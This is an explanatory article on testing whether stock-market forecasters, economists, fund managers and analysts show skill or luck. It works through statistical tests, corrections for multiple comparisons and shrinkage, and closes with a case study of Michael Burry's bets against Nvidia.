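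Commentators and analysts sometimes reply that their numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because a bold statement is meant to persuade or entertain. This is partly true. *The asymmetric mispricing information in analysts' target prices* notes that analysts often issue "strategically magnified" targets to draw investors' attention to what they know. An analyst who sets a target 50% above the current price may expect a rise of only 20%. The target could still be useful if the stocks with that analyst's boldest targets regularly outperformed the analyst's other stocks, so a grader can fairly test how the analyst ranks stocks as well as the numbers.

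But if "Nvidia will double" was entertainment, the commentator can't count it as a forecast after the shares double. The simplest policy is to ask beforehand whether a statement is a forecast, and to leave it out of the calibration test if it isn't. The grader can still take the words at face value and publish a separate score, labeled as a measure of what happened to listeners who believed them. That score may be more useful to someone deciding whether to act on the next call, since a listener who buys shares because of an exaggeration loses as much money as one misled by an honest mistake.

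## Separating skill from luck in a record of calls

In the third quarter of 2026, anyone who predicted that every S&P 500 company would beat its EPS consensus was right 84% of the time. An analyst who studied each company carefully and also got 84% right did no better than that rule. To find out whether a record shows skill, a grader can take six steps:

1. Collect every call the forecaster made.
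2. Choose a benchmark forecast, meaning a simple one that needs no skill.
3. Measure how much better the calls did than the benchmark.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a gain that large.
5. Allow for the number of forecasters examined.
6. Repeat the test on later calls.

Forecasters who publish their own records often don't list every call they made. *CFRA Called It* (Jarvis, 2026) reviews the research firm CFRA's forecasts for the year. Its summary leads with gains of about 356% at Micron, 233% at Marvell and 136% at AMD, and credits the firm's view of AI infrastructure. It also includes some failures, such as Meta, whose advertising business grew as CFRA had forecast but whose shares did not follow. The review is more candid than most of its kind, but a grader would still need every rating that CFRA had in force in January. The three chip stocks also rose on the same idea,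 so they are closer to one successful call than to three.

### Choosing a benchmark

CFRA compared its calls with an index that gives every large US company equal weight. An index of chip shares would be a harder benchmark for Micron, because it would show whether CFRA chose better chip companies or just favored the sector in a good year. Earnings forecasts also need a benchmark from the same sector. About nine in ten technology companies have beaten the EPS consensus in recent seasons, so a forecaster who covers only technology and gets 88% right has done better than the 84% rate for the whole index, but no better than someone who predicts a beat for every technology company.

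A forecasting record can look impressive until it is compared with a simple benchmark. *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues) cites an analysis by the columnist Nir Kaissar of strategists' forecasts for the S&P 500 from 1999 to 2016. The strategists began with the index's current level and added a few percent. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.76 with the index's level at the end of the year, slightly lower than the correlation of about 0.81 for its level at the end of the previous year.

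A forecaster can also know something useful and still have a lower hit rate than the benchmark. Suppose 84 of 100 companies beat the consensus and a forecaster predicted ten misses.

| | Company beat | Company missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted a beat | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Predicted a miss | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The forecaster was right 82 times, two fewer than someone who always predicted a beat. But 40% of the companies the forecaster predicted would miss did miss, compared with 16% of all companies, so those predictions would have been valuable to a client who wanted to avoid misses.

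Roy Henriksson and Robert Merton published a test in 1981 that can detect this kind of knowledge. It adds the share of beats that the forecaster predicted to the share of misses that the forecaster predicted:

78/84 + 4/16 = 93% + 25% = 118%

Someone who always predicts a beat gets 100% of the beats and 0% of the misses right, and someone who names ten misses at random gets 90% and 10% right on average. Both totals are 100%, so only a higher total suggests skill. Picking ten names at random would find four or more of the 16 misses about 5% of the time, so this record is promising but not conclusive.

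Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann's test, from 1992, starts from the hit rate. It first calculates the rate to expect if the forecasts had nothing to do with the outcomes. Here the forecaster predicted a beat 90% of the time and companies beat 84% of the time, so the expected rate is

0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 77.2%

The actual rate was 4.8 points higher. Dividing that by its standard error gives 2.2, and a higher value would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. But this test relies on a large-sample approximation, and four correct predictions of a miss are too few for it, so the 5% from the first test is more trustworthy. Both calculations assume that the companies' results are independent.

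### How many calls it takes

For calls that have an even chance of coming true, such as whether a share will beat the median share in its sector, the benchmark is 50%. Someone guessing at random would get at least six out of ten calls right 38% of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 only 3% of the time.

A grader can work out in advance how many calls a test needs. Suppose the test should wrongly credit an unskilled forecaster no more than 5% of the time, and should recognize a skilled one 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. If the benchmark hit rate is b and the skilled forecaster's true hit rate is s, the number of independent calls needed is about

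n = [(1.645 × √(b(1 − b)) + 0.842 × √(s(1 − s))) / (s − b)]²

The two constants come from the normal distribution. It exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, and lies below 0.842 standard deviations above its mean 80% of the time. For a true hit rate of 60% against a benchmark of 50%, the formula gives

n = [(0.822 + 0.412) / 0.10]² = about 153

Demonstrating a true hit rate of 55% takes about 616 calls. Halving the advantage over chance roughly quadruples the number of calls needed, because that number depends on the inverse square of the advantage. A forecaster who makes one independent call a month would need almost 13 years to demonstrate a 60% hit rate and 51 years to demonstrate 55%.

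Short records are just as poor at showing that someone lacks skill. With 20 calls, a forecaster needs at least 15 hits to pass the 5% test. Someone whose true rate is 60% will get that many only 13% of the time, so the test will miss about seven out of eight such forecasters.

Overlapping calls make the wait even longer. Someone who forecasts the next twelve months of the market every month for three years has made 36 calls about only three separate years.

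### When many forecasters are examined

If 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, about one will get ten heads, since each person's chance is 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one will is 62%. Journalists who look for the person who called the last ten market turns are choosing from a similarly large group, and they seldom report how many people were in it.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of people examined. With 1,000 forecasters, each then needs a record that an unskilled person would achieve only once in 20,000 attempts. Ten heads in a row is not enough, but fifteen is. This makes it unlikely that even one unskilled forecaster will pass, but most of the skilled ones will fail too.

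Controlling the false-discovery rate is a compromise. It allows some mistakes but limits them to a chosen share of the forecasters who pass. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed the usual method in 1995. For a limit of 10%, it works like this:

1. For each forecaster, calculate the chance that someone without skill would do at least as well. This is the p-value.
2. Put the p-values in order from smallest to largest.
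3. Find the last one in the list that is no larger than 10% times its position divided by the number of forecasters. The 40th of 1,000, for example, must be no larger than 0.4%.
4. Accept that forecaster and everyone above.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 forecasters have a true hit rate of 60%, the other 900 guess with a 50% chance of being right, and each makes 153 independent calls. The table shows roughly how many would pass under each rule.

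| Rule | Skilled forecasters who pass (of 100) | Unskilled forecasters who pass (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test for each person | 80 | 45 |
| False-discovery rate of 10% | 46 | 5 |
| 5% divided by 1,000 | 7 | almost none |

With the ordinary 5% test, more than a third of the forecasters who pass would have no skill. The best rule depends on whether it is worse to trust an unskilled forecaster or to overlook a skilled one. An editor looking for a few people to interview could use the 5% test, but an investor about to entrust someone with their savings probably should not.

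A yes-or-no verdict also discards information, and a listener may care more about how likely the forecaster is to be right next time. The best estimate of that usually lies between the forecaster's own record and the group's average. Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for moving an estimate toward the average. In the invented group, someone who got ten out of ten would have only about a 41% chance of being one of the skilled 100, and would have a 54% chance of being right on the next call.

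When skill varies smoothly across a group, a formula like the earlier one for a company's growth gives the approximate estimate:

group average + w × (record − group average)

with w = V / (V + C). V is the variance of the forecasters' true hit rates, and C is the variance that chance adds to a record, about 0.25/n for n independent calls near 50%. V can be estimated by measuring how much the records vary and subtracting C. If true hit rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points around 50%, a forecaster with 70% over 50 calls should expect about 57% in future. With the same record over 500 calls, the estimate would be 67%.

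### Market commentators

Alfred Cowles, an American economist, used several of these ideas in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933). He found that about 7,500 recommendations of individual shares, made by 16 financial services between 1928 and mid-1932, did worse than the average share by 1.43% a year. He also found that 24 publications that forecast the whole market did, as a group, 4% a year worse than random forecasts.

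A few of the 24 had done well, so Cowles drew cards to create imaginary forecasters who acted at random. The best real records were little, if any, better than the best expected from chance. Some of the worst were too bad for chance to explain easily. The right test compares the best real records with the best random ones, because the winner of a contest will nearly always look skilled next to an average player.

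CXO Advisory, LeCompte's research site, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, collecting 6,582 public forecasts of the US stock market made by 68 experts between 1998 and 2012. According to its *Guru Grades* (2026), 46.9% were right. The grading took account of the market's usual rise, so a bullish forecast for the next six months was graded wrong if the index gained only 1%. That makes the score hard to compare with hit rates from studies that count any rise as a success.

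David Nassar, who wrote books on day trading, ranked first, with 68% of his 44 forecasts correct. A coin-tosser would do at least that well about 1.1% of the time, but there is a 54% chance that at least one of 68 coin-tossers would. Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?* adds that the forecasts covered just 18 months.

The investor Ken Fisher, in second place, had a slightly lower score but much stronger evidence of skill. Fisher was right in 66% of 120 forecasts, which a coin-tosser would manage about once in 5,000 attempts. The chance that at least one of 68 coin-tossers would do so is between 1% and 2%. But CXO Advisory warns that consecutive forecasts by the same person often overlap. If Fisher's 120 forecasts carried only as much information as 60 independent ones, the chance that at least one of 68 coin-tossers would match his accuracy would be more than a third.

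Bailey and colleagues regraded the same forecasters because they thought some calls should count more than others. They gave forecasts that looked more than nine months ahead four times the weight of those that looked ahead a month or less, and specific forecasts twice the weight of vague ones. A program assigned most of the weights by looking for keywords such as "soon". They counted 6,627 forecasts, but LeCompte, in *Guru Re-grades*, says the source data contain 6,582 and that the counts differ for four forecasters.

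The new weights lowered the scores of 62% of the forecasters, and the average forecaster moved 4.6 places in the ranking. John Buckingham rose from eleventh to first, with a weighted score of 79%. But he had made only 17 forecasts and got about ten right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least as well 31% of the time. The weights may be closer to what investors care about, but they also leave more room for luck, because a specific long-range forecast could count eight times as much as a vague short-range one, and a few calls could dominate a score. Bailey and colleagues conclude that some forecasters did very well, but that most forecasters' results did not differ significantly from chance.

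CXO Advisory's second study grades predictions made since 2022. On the dates of those predictions, a bullish call would have been right 62% of the time and a bearish call only 23%, so a commentator's score depends heavily on how often they were bullish. The table gives each commentator's score up to December 2, 2026, and the last column shows the score expected from their stance alone.

| Commentator | Calls | Share bullish | Right | Expected from stance alone |
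|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Yardeni | 51 | 78% | 71% | 53% |
| Sam Stovall | 62 | 69% | 58% | 50% |
| Gary Kaltbaum | 139 | 49% | 42% | 42% |
| Tom Lee | 74 | 93% | 43% | 59% |
| Jeremy Grantham | 52 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Grantham scored 19%, close to what an unskilled forecaster would score by always being bearish in a rising market. Lee scored 43%, which is 16 points below what his almost constant bullishness predicts and suggests poor timing. Yardeni did much better than his stance predicts, which makes his record the most interesting of the group but not yet proof of skill. Although an unskilled forecaster with the same mix of calls would match his score only about 1% of the time if the calls were independent, the chance that the best of the 21 graded commentators would do so by luck is roughly one in six.

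### Testing on later calls

The best way to avoid mistaking luck for skill is to choose the forecaster first and count only the calls made afterward. CXO Advisory notes that forecasters may tend to have a lucky start, which attracts the media or gives them the confidence to publish. A grader should therefore leave out the calls that made someone famous, however good they were, because they are why anyone is examining the record.

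Eight people have grades in both of CXO Advisory's studies, which allows a small test of whether success lasts. The correlation between their earlier and later scores is 0.63, but it falls to about zero after subtracting from each later score the score expected from that person's stance since 2022. Some of the eight have been bearish nearly all the time since then, and the resulting low scores look like a persistent lack of skill. Eight people are too few to settle the question, and the earlier scores should ideally be corrected in the same way.

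The eight also show why a grader should be careful with a good past score. Louis Navellier was right in 60% of 152 forecasts in the first study but 46% of 48 in the second, even though 90% of the later calls were bullish.

Tests of this kind can also miss real skill. If a grader ranks people on a few months of results, luck largely decides who makes the top group, and that group may do no better later even if some of its members are good. A grader who tracks only the people still forecasting will overrate the profession, because those with poor records are more likely to have quit.

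### Economists and fund managers

Economists' forecasts are a good test of skill because many economists forecast the same figures every month. In *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020) examined Bloomberg's surveys of 14 US economic variables, with hundreds of forecasters and more than 1,000 comparisons in some tests. They looked for specialists who were good at one variable, generalists who were good at many, and forecasters who were unusually accurate during a particular event.

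Their method resembles Cowles's cards. It repeatedly draws random samples from the real data, a technique called the bootstrap, to estimate how large the best forecaster's lead would be if nobody were truly better than the benchmark. An economist shows skill only if the actual lead is larger than that. When Qu and colleagues compared economists one at a time with the average forecast of their peers, some appeared to be better, but almost none did after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

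The best economists did clearly beat a simple statistical model that predicts each figure from its own past values. So economists know something, but the average of their forecasts already includes most of it. A reader choosing whom to believe can get that average for free, and nobody has reliably beaten it.

Event-specific skill is especially hard to establish. An economist who correctly forecast unemployment, house prices and industrial production in 2008 may have made one good judgment about the financial crisis, and all three forecasts may have followed from it.

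Investment funds offer longer records, and their managers have a strong reason to be right. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) studied US share funds from 1984 to 2006. They estimated each fund's alpha, its return beyond that of a passive portfolio with similar characteristics. They then subtracted each fund's alpha from its returns, which left realistic ups and downs but no skill, and drew months at random from these adjusted returns 10,000 times.

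About 30% of the real funds had a positive alpha after expenses, but comparison with the artificial funds, which had no skill, suggests that most of that 30% were lucky. Real funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample. Yet in about 90% of the simulations, the 90th percentile of the artificial funds did better. The top 3% of real funds probably included some skilled managers, but investors couldn't tell them from the lucky ones. As a group, the top 3% had an estimated true alpha of about zero, no better than that of cheap index funds.

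Before expenses, Fama and French did find evidence of skill, both good and bad. They estimated that true alphas had a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. The average standard error of a fund's estimated alpha was 0.28% a month, or about 3.4% a year, so the shrinkage formula gives a weight of

1.25² / (1.25² + 3.36²) = 0.12

Investors should therefore expect a fund that had beaten its benchmark by 5% a year before expenses to beat it by only about 0.6% a year in future. Average expenses were about 1.3%, so those investors would probably still trail the benchmark.

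Other researchers dispute how rare skill is. An earlier study by Robert Kosowski and colleagues found that a substantial share of funds outperformed. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested that study's method and Fama and French's on simulated funds whose skill they knew. The earlier method often credited funds that had no skill. Fama and French's often missed real skill, partly because they included funds with very short histories, which made extreme results look like a normal product of chance. With corrected methods, Harvey and Liu found more evidence of skill than Fama and French had, but less than Kosowski and colleagues.

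*Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015) measures skill in dollars instead of percentages. A manager who beats the benchmark by 1% with $1 billion adds $10 million, while one who beats it by 5% with $10 million adds only $500,000. The paper estimates that the average fund extracted about $3.2 million a year from the markets, and that large differences between funds lasted as long as ten years. If good managers attract more money and charge for their skill, they can create a lot of value without giving investors a high return.

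### Analysts' recommendations and earnings forecasts

The case for lasting skill is stronger for analysts who cover individual companies. Michael Mikhail, Beverly Walther and Richard Willis found in 2004 that analysts whose stock recommendations had been profitable tended to do well again, and those with poor records tended to do badly again. Walther said in Kellogg Insight's *Bucks Not a Matter of Luck* that some analysts "are more skilled in giving good advice".

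Crane and Crotty (2020), in *How Skilled Are Security Analysts?*, go further and conclude that most analysts are skilled. They divide analysts into a better and a weaker type, and use the whole spread of results to estimate how common each type is. On average, even the weaker analysts' recommendation changes came with abnormal returns in the right direction. Both types could profit from public news, so the better analysts stood out mainly by finding new information. Swedroe's *Different Types Of Skill* reports that the study covered nearly 5,000 analysts between 1993 and 2015. Analysts who issued many recommendations a year were less likely to be skilled.

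Studies of smaller groups of calls and of amateurs have found similar evidence. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* (Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues, 2020) found that the shares analysts named as their best ideas were better investments than their ordinary buy recommendations, even though the companies were more likely to be clients of the analyst's bank. *Social Media Analysts’ Skill* (Dim, 2025) classifies 56% of nonprofessional analysts on social media as skilled.

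These results don't conflict with those for funds as much as they seem to. A fund has to beat its benchmark after trading costs and fees, whereas a study of recommendations can give credit for returns that no client could have captured. If a respected analyst upgrades a company and the shares jump 3% within minutes, the analyst gets credit for the jump, but a reader who buys afterward does not get the 3%. Some of the jump may also come from the analyst's influence, not from insight into the company. Mikhail and colleagues themselves found that trading on the recommendations of previously successful analysts was unprofitable, according to Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues (2004), in *Are all analysts equal?*

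It is easier to estimate that most analysts are skilled than to identify which ones are. The estimate combines thousands of records, but judging one analyst relies on a single record, which is more affected by luck.

Earnings forecasts avoid the problem of influence because an analyst can't raise a company's profit by forecasting it. Chan and colleagues compared analysts' forecasts of annual earnings from 1984 to 2002, taken six months before the end of each company's fiscal year. For each company, they ranked the analysts from least to most accurate, so that nobody gained from covering companies with predictable profits. They then averaged each analyst's ranks.

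Analysts' accuracy persisted only slightly. Of those in the top quarter over three years, 21% were in the top quarter again the following year, 16% fell to the bottom quarter, and the rest were in between or stopped forecasting. The correlation between an analyst's three-year score and the next year's score was 0.09.

The ranking did little to predict analysts' errors the following year. Over the period used for the ranking, the typical error was 12.66 cents a share for the best quarter of analysts and 20.14 cents for the worst quarter, a gap of about 7.5 cents. In the following year, the errors were 14.51 and 14.87 cents, a gap of 0.36 cents. About 95% of the apparent difference between good and bad analysts had disappeared.

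Other traits also helped predict accuracy. Analysts at large brokers did better, perhaps because they had more resources and better access to managers. So did analysts whom *Institutional Investor* magazine had named as stars based on a poll of fund managers, but their advantage was small, about 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The typical analyst had covered a given company for only two years, which is far too short to establish a personal record on it.

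### Forecasting profits and forecasting prices

An analyst can be good at forecasting profits but have little success predicting share prices. An earnings forecast can stay right after everyone has heard it, but the share price soon reflects any forecast that investors believe. This may happen faster with better analysts because investors trust them more, which leaves less time to profit from their forecasts. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that prices react more strongly when prestigious analysts change their estimates. So a long record of accurate earnings forecasts is good evidence about an analyst's next earnings forecast, but judging their price calls requires a separate record of those calls.

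That record should include more than the hit rate. *Performance Evaluation of Zero Net-Investment Strategies* (Jordà and Taylor, 2011) gives an example of an investment that is equally likely to gain 1%, gain 2%, lose 1% or lose 2%. An investor can bet on a rise or a fall. One signal always predicts the direction of the small moves but is barely better than guessing on the large ones. Another always predicts the direction of the large moves but is barely better than guessing on the small ones.

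| Signal | Right direction | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable on small moves | 79% | 0.66% |
| Reliable on large moves | 77% | 1.04% |

The signal with the lower hit rate earns over 50% more than the other. Differences can be much larger in real markets. For example, a commentator who is right about ten quiet months and wrong about one crash may have a 91% hit rate and a large loss.

Cowles's study examined the editorials of William Peter Hamilton, the editor of *The Wall Street Journal*. Hamilton announced changes in the market's outlook 90 times between 1904 and 1929, and was right 45 times. Cowles calculated that following the editorials would have earned 12% a year, less than the 15.5% from holding shares. In 1998 Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Alok Kumar reexamined the editorials and found that the returns were good for the risk, which was lower because Hamilton's advice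 had kept investors out of the market part of the time. The 50% hit rate did not reflect this because it counted every call equally.

Profits can also be misleading. If a forecaster recommended 20 shares, and Micron rose 356% while the other 19 did not move, the average gain would be an excellent 17.8%, but all the evidence of skill would come from a single call.

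## Evaluating calls on a single famous stock

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, bet against Nvidia's shares at least three times between September 2025 and July 2026. The table shows the change in share price from each bet to two later dates.

| Bet | Share price then | Change by mid-October 2026 (about $226) | Change by November 25, 2026 (about $142) |
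|---|---|---|---|
| Put options held on September 30, 2025 | $186.58 | +21% | −24% |
| Bet of June 30, 2026 | $198.09 | +14% | −28% |
| Addition of July 25, 2026 | $210.28 | +7% | −32% |

All three bets looked wrong in mid-October but right six weeks later, after Nvidia's shares had fallen. A grader who counted them separately would have gone from zero hits to three because of that one fall.

The June and July prices come from *华尔街最著名的“乌鸦嘴”，这次又盯上了英伟达* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 钛媒体. The article describes the July addition as a 4.5% loss by the end of that month, when the shares stood at $200.75. This is a mistake, because the addition was a bet against the shares at $210.28 and gained when they fell.

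### Several calls, one outcome

Calls on one company share an outcome, and they usually overlap in time and rest on the same argument. *Michael Burry and Elon Musk Disagree on NVIDIA* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the consensus price target for Nvidia on November 23, 2026 was $244.18, about 47% above the share price that afternoon. If the shares reach that level within a year, dozens of analysts will be right together, and their success will be weak evidence of which of them understood the company.

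The formula for the effective sample size, used earlier for Nvidia's quarterly results, measures how much the overlap costs. The average of n independent outcomes, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/n. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger:

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Setting this equal to the variance of m independent outcomes, σ²/m, gives

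m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five calls with a correlation ρ of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent calls. As the number of calls n grows, the equivalent number of independent calls m approaches 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here, so even a thousand such calls would be worth less than two independent ones.

This matters most when a listener is deciding whether a caller has skill. Suppose one commentator in ten is skilled and gets 70% of even-odds calls right, while the others get 50%. Before hearing any calls, the odds that a given commentator is skilled are 1 to 9. Each success multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, because a skilled commentator is 1.4 times as likely to succeed. After five independent successes,

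odds = (1/9) × 1.4⁵ = 0.60, so the probability is 0.60/1.60 = 37%

Five successes with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5:

odds = (1/9) × 1.4^1.5 = 0.18, so the probability is 0.18/1.18 = 15%

Using the effective sample size as the exponent is an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which includes the correlation directly when calculating the chance of five successes, gives 16%, so the approximation adds little error here.

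A listener can therefore learn more about the caller from calls on other companies. If five successful calls concerned unrelated businesses and had a correlation of only 0.1, they would provide as much evidence as 3.6 independent calls and raise the probability to 27%. Each independent failure multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

### How one success makes a forecaster famous

After a crash, journalists look for people who predicted it, which favors people who predict crashes often. Suppose shares crash in one year out of ten and there are 100 commentators. Eighty are careful and predict a crash in 10% of crash years and 1% of other years. The other twenty are rash and predict a crash in 60% of crash years and 50% of other years.

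When a crash comes, eight careful commentators and twelve rash ones will have predicted it, and these twenty become famous. Rash commentators make up a fifth of the profession but three-fifths of this group. They also make nearly all of the group's later crash predictions, because the careful eight seldom make any. The next time one of the twenty predicts a crash, the chance of it happening is 13%, barely above the base rate of 10%.

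Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang derived a similar result from a formal model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010). According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals make extreme calls more often, so they are more likely to be right when something extreme happens.

In an invented example, companies' sales grow by 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each forecaster sees a signal that equals the true growth plus an error with the same standard deviation. A careful forecaster makes the most accurate forecast by going only halfway from 10% to the signal, because half of the signal's variation is error. A forecaster who overreacts uses the signal itself as the forecast. For a company that grows by 33%, the overreacting forecaster has a 62% chance of having forecast growth above 30%, compared with 4%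 for the careful one. Yet across all companies, the overreacting forecaster's mean squared error is twice the careful one's.

Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and in *The Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economists. The survey data covered three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts, according to Warwick Business School. An outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse overall records, and the economist with the highest number and share of correct extreme forecasts had by far the worst record. The most accurate forecasters stayed closest to conventional wisdom, according to *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013).

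The survey evidence is weaker than the model. A critic on the website Daily Speculations objected that the study used data only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, although many more years were available, and that it measured accuracy in a way nobody else did. Three years may include only a few extreme outcomes, and several economists could have succeeded by predicting the same one. The study also covered interest rates and inflation, where the consensus may be harder to improve on than it is for a single company. It supports giving little weight to one spectacular success, but it can't show that any particular famous forecaster is rash.

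Burry's record since 2008 is mixed. A bet against Tesla that began in late 2020 probably lost money, according to 钛媒体. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Big Short vs Big Banks?* (2025) recalls that Burry posted "Sell" on Twitter in January 2023 and later admitted he was wrong. Burry has also said that he profited from the pandemic crash of 2020 and foresaw the end of the 2021 craze for "meme" shares such as GameStop. If those were four independent calls at even odds, two hits and two misses would lower the 10% prior to 7%. This calculation leaves out the mortgage bet that made Burry famous and relies on his word for both hits.

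钛媒体 finds that Burry's successful calls combined a structural problem with a clear trigger, such as the wave of mortgage defaults, while calls based only on high prices failed on timing. This is a sensible idea to test on later calls, but it is a weak explanation of past ones. A trigger is easy to identify once a market has fallen, and nobody could have foreseen the pandemic by studying company accounts.

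Other investors with similar reputations disagree with Burry. Steve Eisman, who also appears in *The Big Short*, declined to bet against Nvidia in the summer of 2026 because its sales and its customers' spending plans were still growing, though he had reduced his own holdings. Jim Chanos, known for betting against the energy company Enron before it collapsed, agreed that the accounting of the AI boom resembled that of the telecom boom. But he thought Nvidia was more attractively priced than similar companies, and bet against private equity firms instead. All three were right about past disasters, so that record alone can't tell a listener which of them to believe.

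### Commentators who never change sides

Someone who always predicts a fall, or always predicts a rise, will eventually be right about nearly any volatile share. If a share has 45% volatility and no drift, as assumed earlier for price targets, the chance that it will at some point trade 20% below today's price is 62% within one year and 82% within five. The chances of a 25% rise are the same, because the two moves are equally large on a logarithmic scale.

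So a pessimist who predicts the fall and an optimist who predicts the rise, neither giving a deadline, each have an 82% chance of being right within five years. At least 64% of the time, both will be right, because a share can fall by 20% and then rise. A listener who hears only from whoever was right most recently will think that one has beaten the other.

Burry doesn't only bet against companies. His September 2025 holdings also included options that would gain if shares in the drugmaker Pfizer or the oil-services company Halliburton rose. InsiderSet's *Michael Burry* lists 82 options positions on 47 companies and funds from successive filings. Scoring all 82 would be a much fairer test than scoring only the one on Nvidia, though the quarterly filings don't show what each option cost or when Burry sold it.

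### Burry's bet against Nvidia

Burry's fund, Scion Asset Management, disclosed the Nvidia puts on November 3, 2025, in the quarterly list of holdings that large US investment managers file with the SEC. Scion held puts on 1 million Nvidia shares worth $187 million and on 5 million shares of the software company Palantir worth $912 million. Sherwood News (2025) noted that such filings don't give an option's strike price, expiry date or cost.

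Together, the two sums were widely reported as a "$1.1 billion" bet, but they were the value of the underlying shares. Sherwood News corrected its article on this point ten days later. According to Parameter, Burry said each position cost about $10 million, so the most he could lose on Nvidia was about 5% of the underlying shares' $187 million value.

An investor may buy a put to insure shares they own, so a put alone isn't a forecast. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry follows up cryptic AI bubble warning* that Scion had stated in an earlier filing that its puts might be hedges, but had not done so in the November one. Burry soon removed most of the doubt by arguing against Nvidia in public. Quartz reported that he closed the fund that month and that it left the SEC's register. The evidence for his later trades is therefore mostly what he has chosen to publish,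 largely in a newsletter that cost $39 a month.

Burry's main argument was a comparison of Nvidia with Cisco in 2000 (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*). He accepted that Nvidia was a strong company, but claimed that Nvidia's customers were building more than they could profitably use and that their accounts hid the problem.

Burry gave no date by which Nvidia's shares should fall. The closest he came was in his reply to a memo Nvidia had sent to analysts, where he wrote that newer chips might become obsolete between 2026 and 2028, according to iTiger's *“Big Short” Investor Burry Responds to NVIDIA Memo, Confirms Holding Put Options*. A grader could therefore reasonably set the end of 2028 as the deadline, as long as it is labeled as the grader's own.

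The result so far depends on the starting price. Burry bought his puts on or before September 30, when the shares were at $186.58. Most readers could not have acted until November 4, when the shares closed at about $199. By November 25, 2026, the shares were at about $142, 29% below the November 4 close, while the S&P 500 had risen by roughly 7%. A share with 45% volatility and no drift has about a 23% chance of falling that far in the same time, so a pessimist with no skill would have had about the same chance of looking this good.

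Comparing Nvidia with other chipmakers makes the call look successful on share price but weakens the argument behind it. AMD sells competing AI chips to many of the same customers, and its shares gained about 136% over the part of 2026 that the research firm CFRA reviewed. If investors had come to believe that customers were overbuilding, AMD's shares should have done poorly too.

### An optimist's call from the same day

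On the day Scion filed its list, Ananda Baruah, an analyst at the investment firm Loop Capital, raised the price target for Nvidia from $250 to $350, the highest on Wall Street. The shares had last closed at $202.49, so the target implied a rise of 73%. Baruah expected Nvidia's shipments of AI chips to double over the next 12 to 15 months and the chips' average price to rise.

| | Burry | Baruah |
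|---|---|---|
| Claim about the shares | They will fall | They will reach $350 |
| Deadline | None given | Twelve months, as is usual for targets |
| Starting price | $186.58 | $202.49 |
| Early November 2026 | About $200, no fall | About $200, target missed |
| November 25, 2026 | About $142, a fall of 24% | Deadline passed |

The early November price comes from *Michael Burry Says Nvidia's Biggest Problem Isn't Jensen Huang* (Duprey, 2026), which gave $166.92 for November 12 and a fall of 16.59% over the previous week. If Burry's call had had the same twelve-month deadline as Baruah's, a grader would have marked both wrong. The shares never came close to Baruah's target, since their highest price that autumn was well below $250.

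Missing the target is weak evidence against Baruah, because a skilled analyst could also have missed it. Under the benchmark for targets set without skill, a share with 45% volatility has only an 11% chance of ending the year 73% higher, so hitting the target would have been strong evidence of skill.

Baruah was right about demand, the reason for the price target, but wrong about how much investors would pay for the resulting profit. Nvidia doesn't publish the number of chips it ships, but its quarterly revenue rose 103%, from $57.0 billion in November 2025 to $115.8 billion a year later. EPS more than doubled, from $1.30 to $2.70. The shares were still at about $200 in early November, so investors were paying roughly half as much for each dollar of quarterly profit as they had a year before.

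### Scoring Burry's reasons

Burry's reasons need the same treatment, because a falling share price can't show which of them was correct.

The argument about depreciation concerns Nvidia's customers. When a cloud company buys chips, it spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them. A company that buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years deducts $10 billion from profit each year, compared with $20 billion if it expects them to last three. The longer estimate makes profit $10 billion a year higher for the first three years. If the chips are useless after that, the company has to write off the remaining $30 billion at once.

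Burry thinks AI chips stay useful for two or three years, while some large customers assume about six. In a post on X in November 2025, he estimated that these companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He wrote that by 2028 this would overstate Oracle's profit by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%. These are the most testable claims in the argument because they include amounts, company names and a year.

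Dubach explains in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* that Nvidia replied that its older chips still earn customers meaningful revenue. Burry answered that his concern was the newer ones. Companies also disagreed about how long equipment lasts. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half. The claim remains unresolved, but it may be the best of Burry's reasons, as 钛媒体 also judges.

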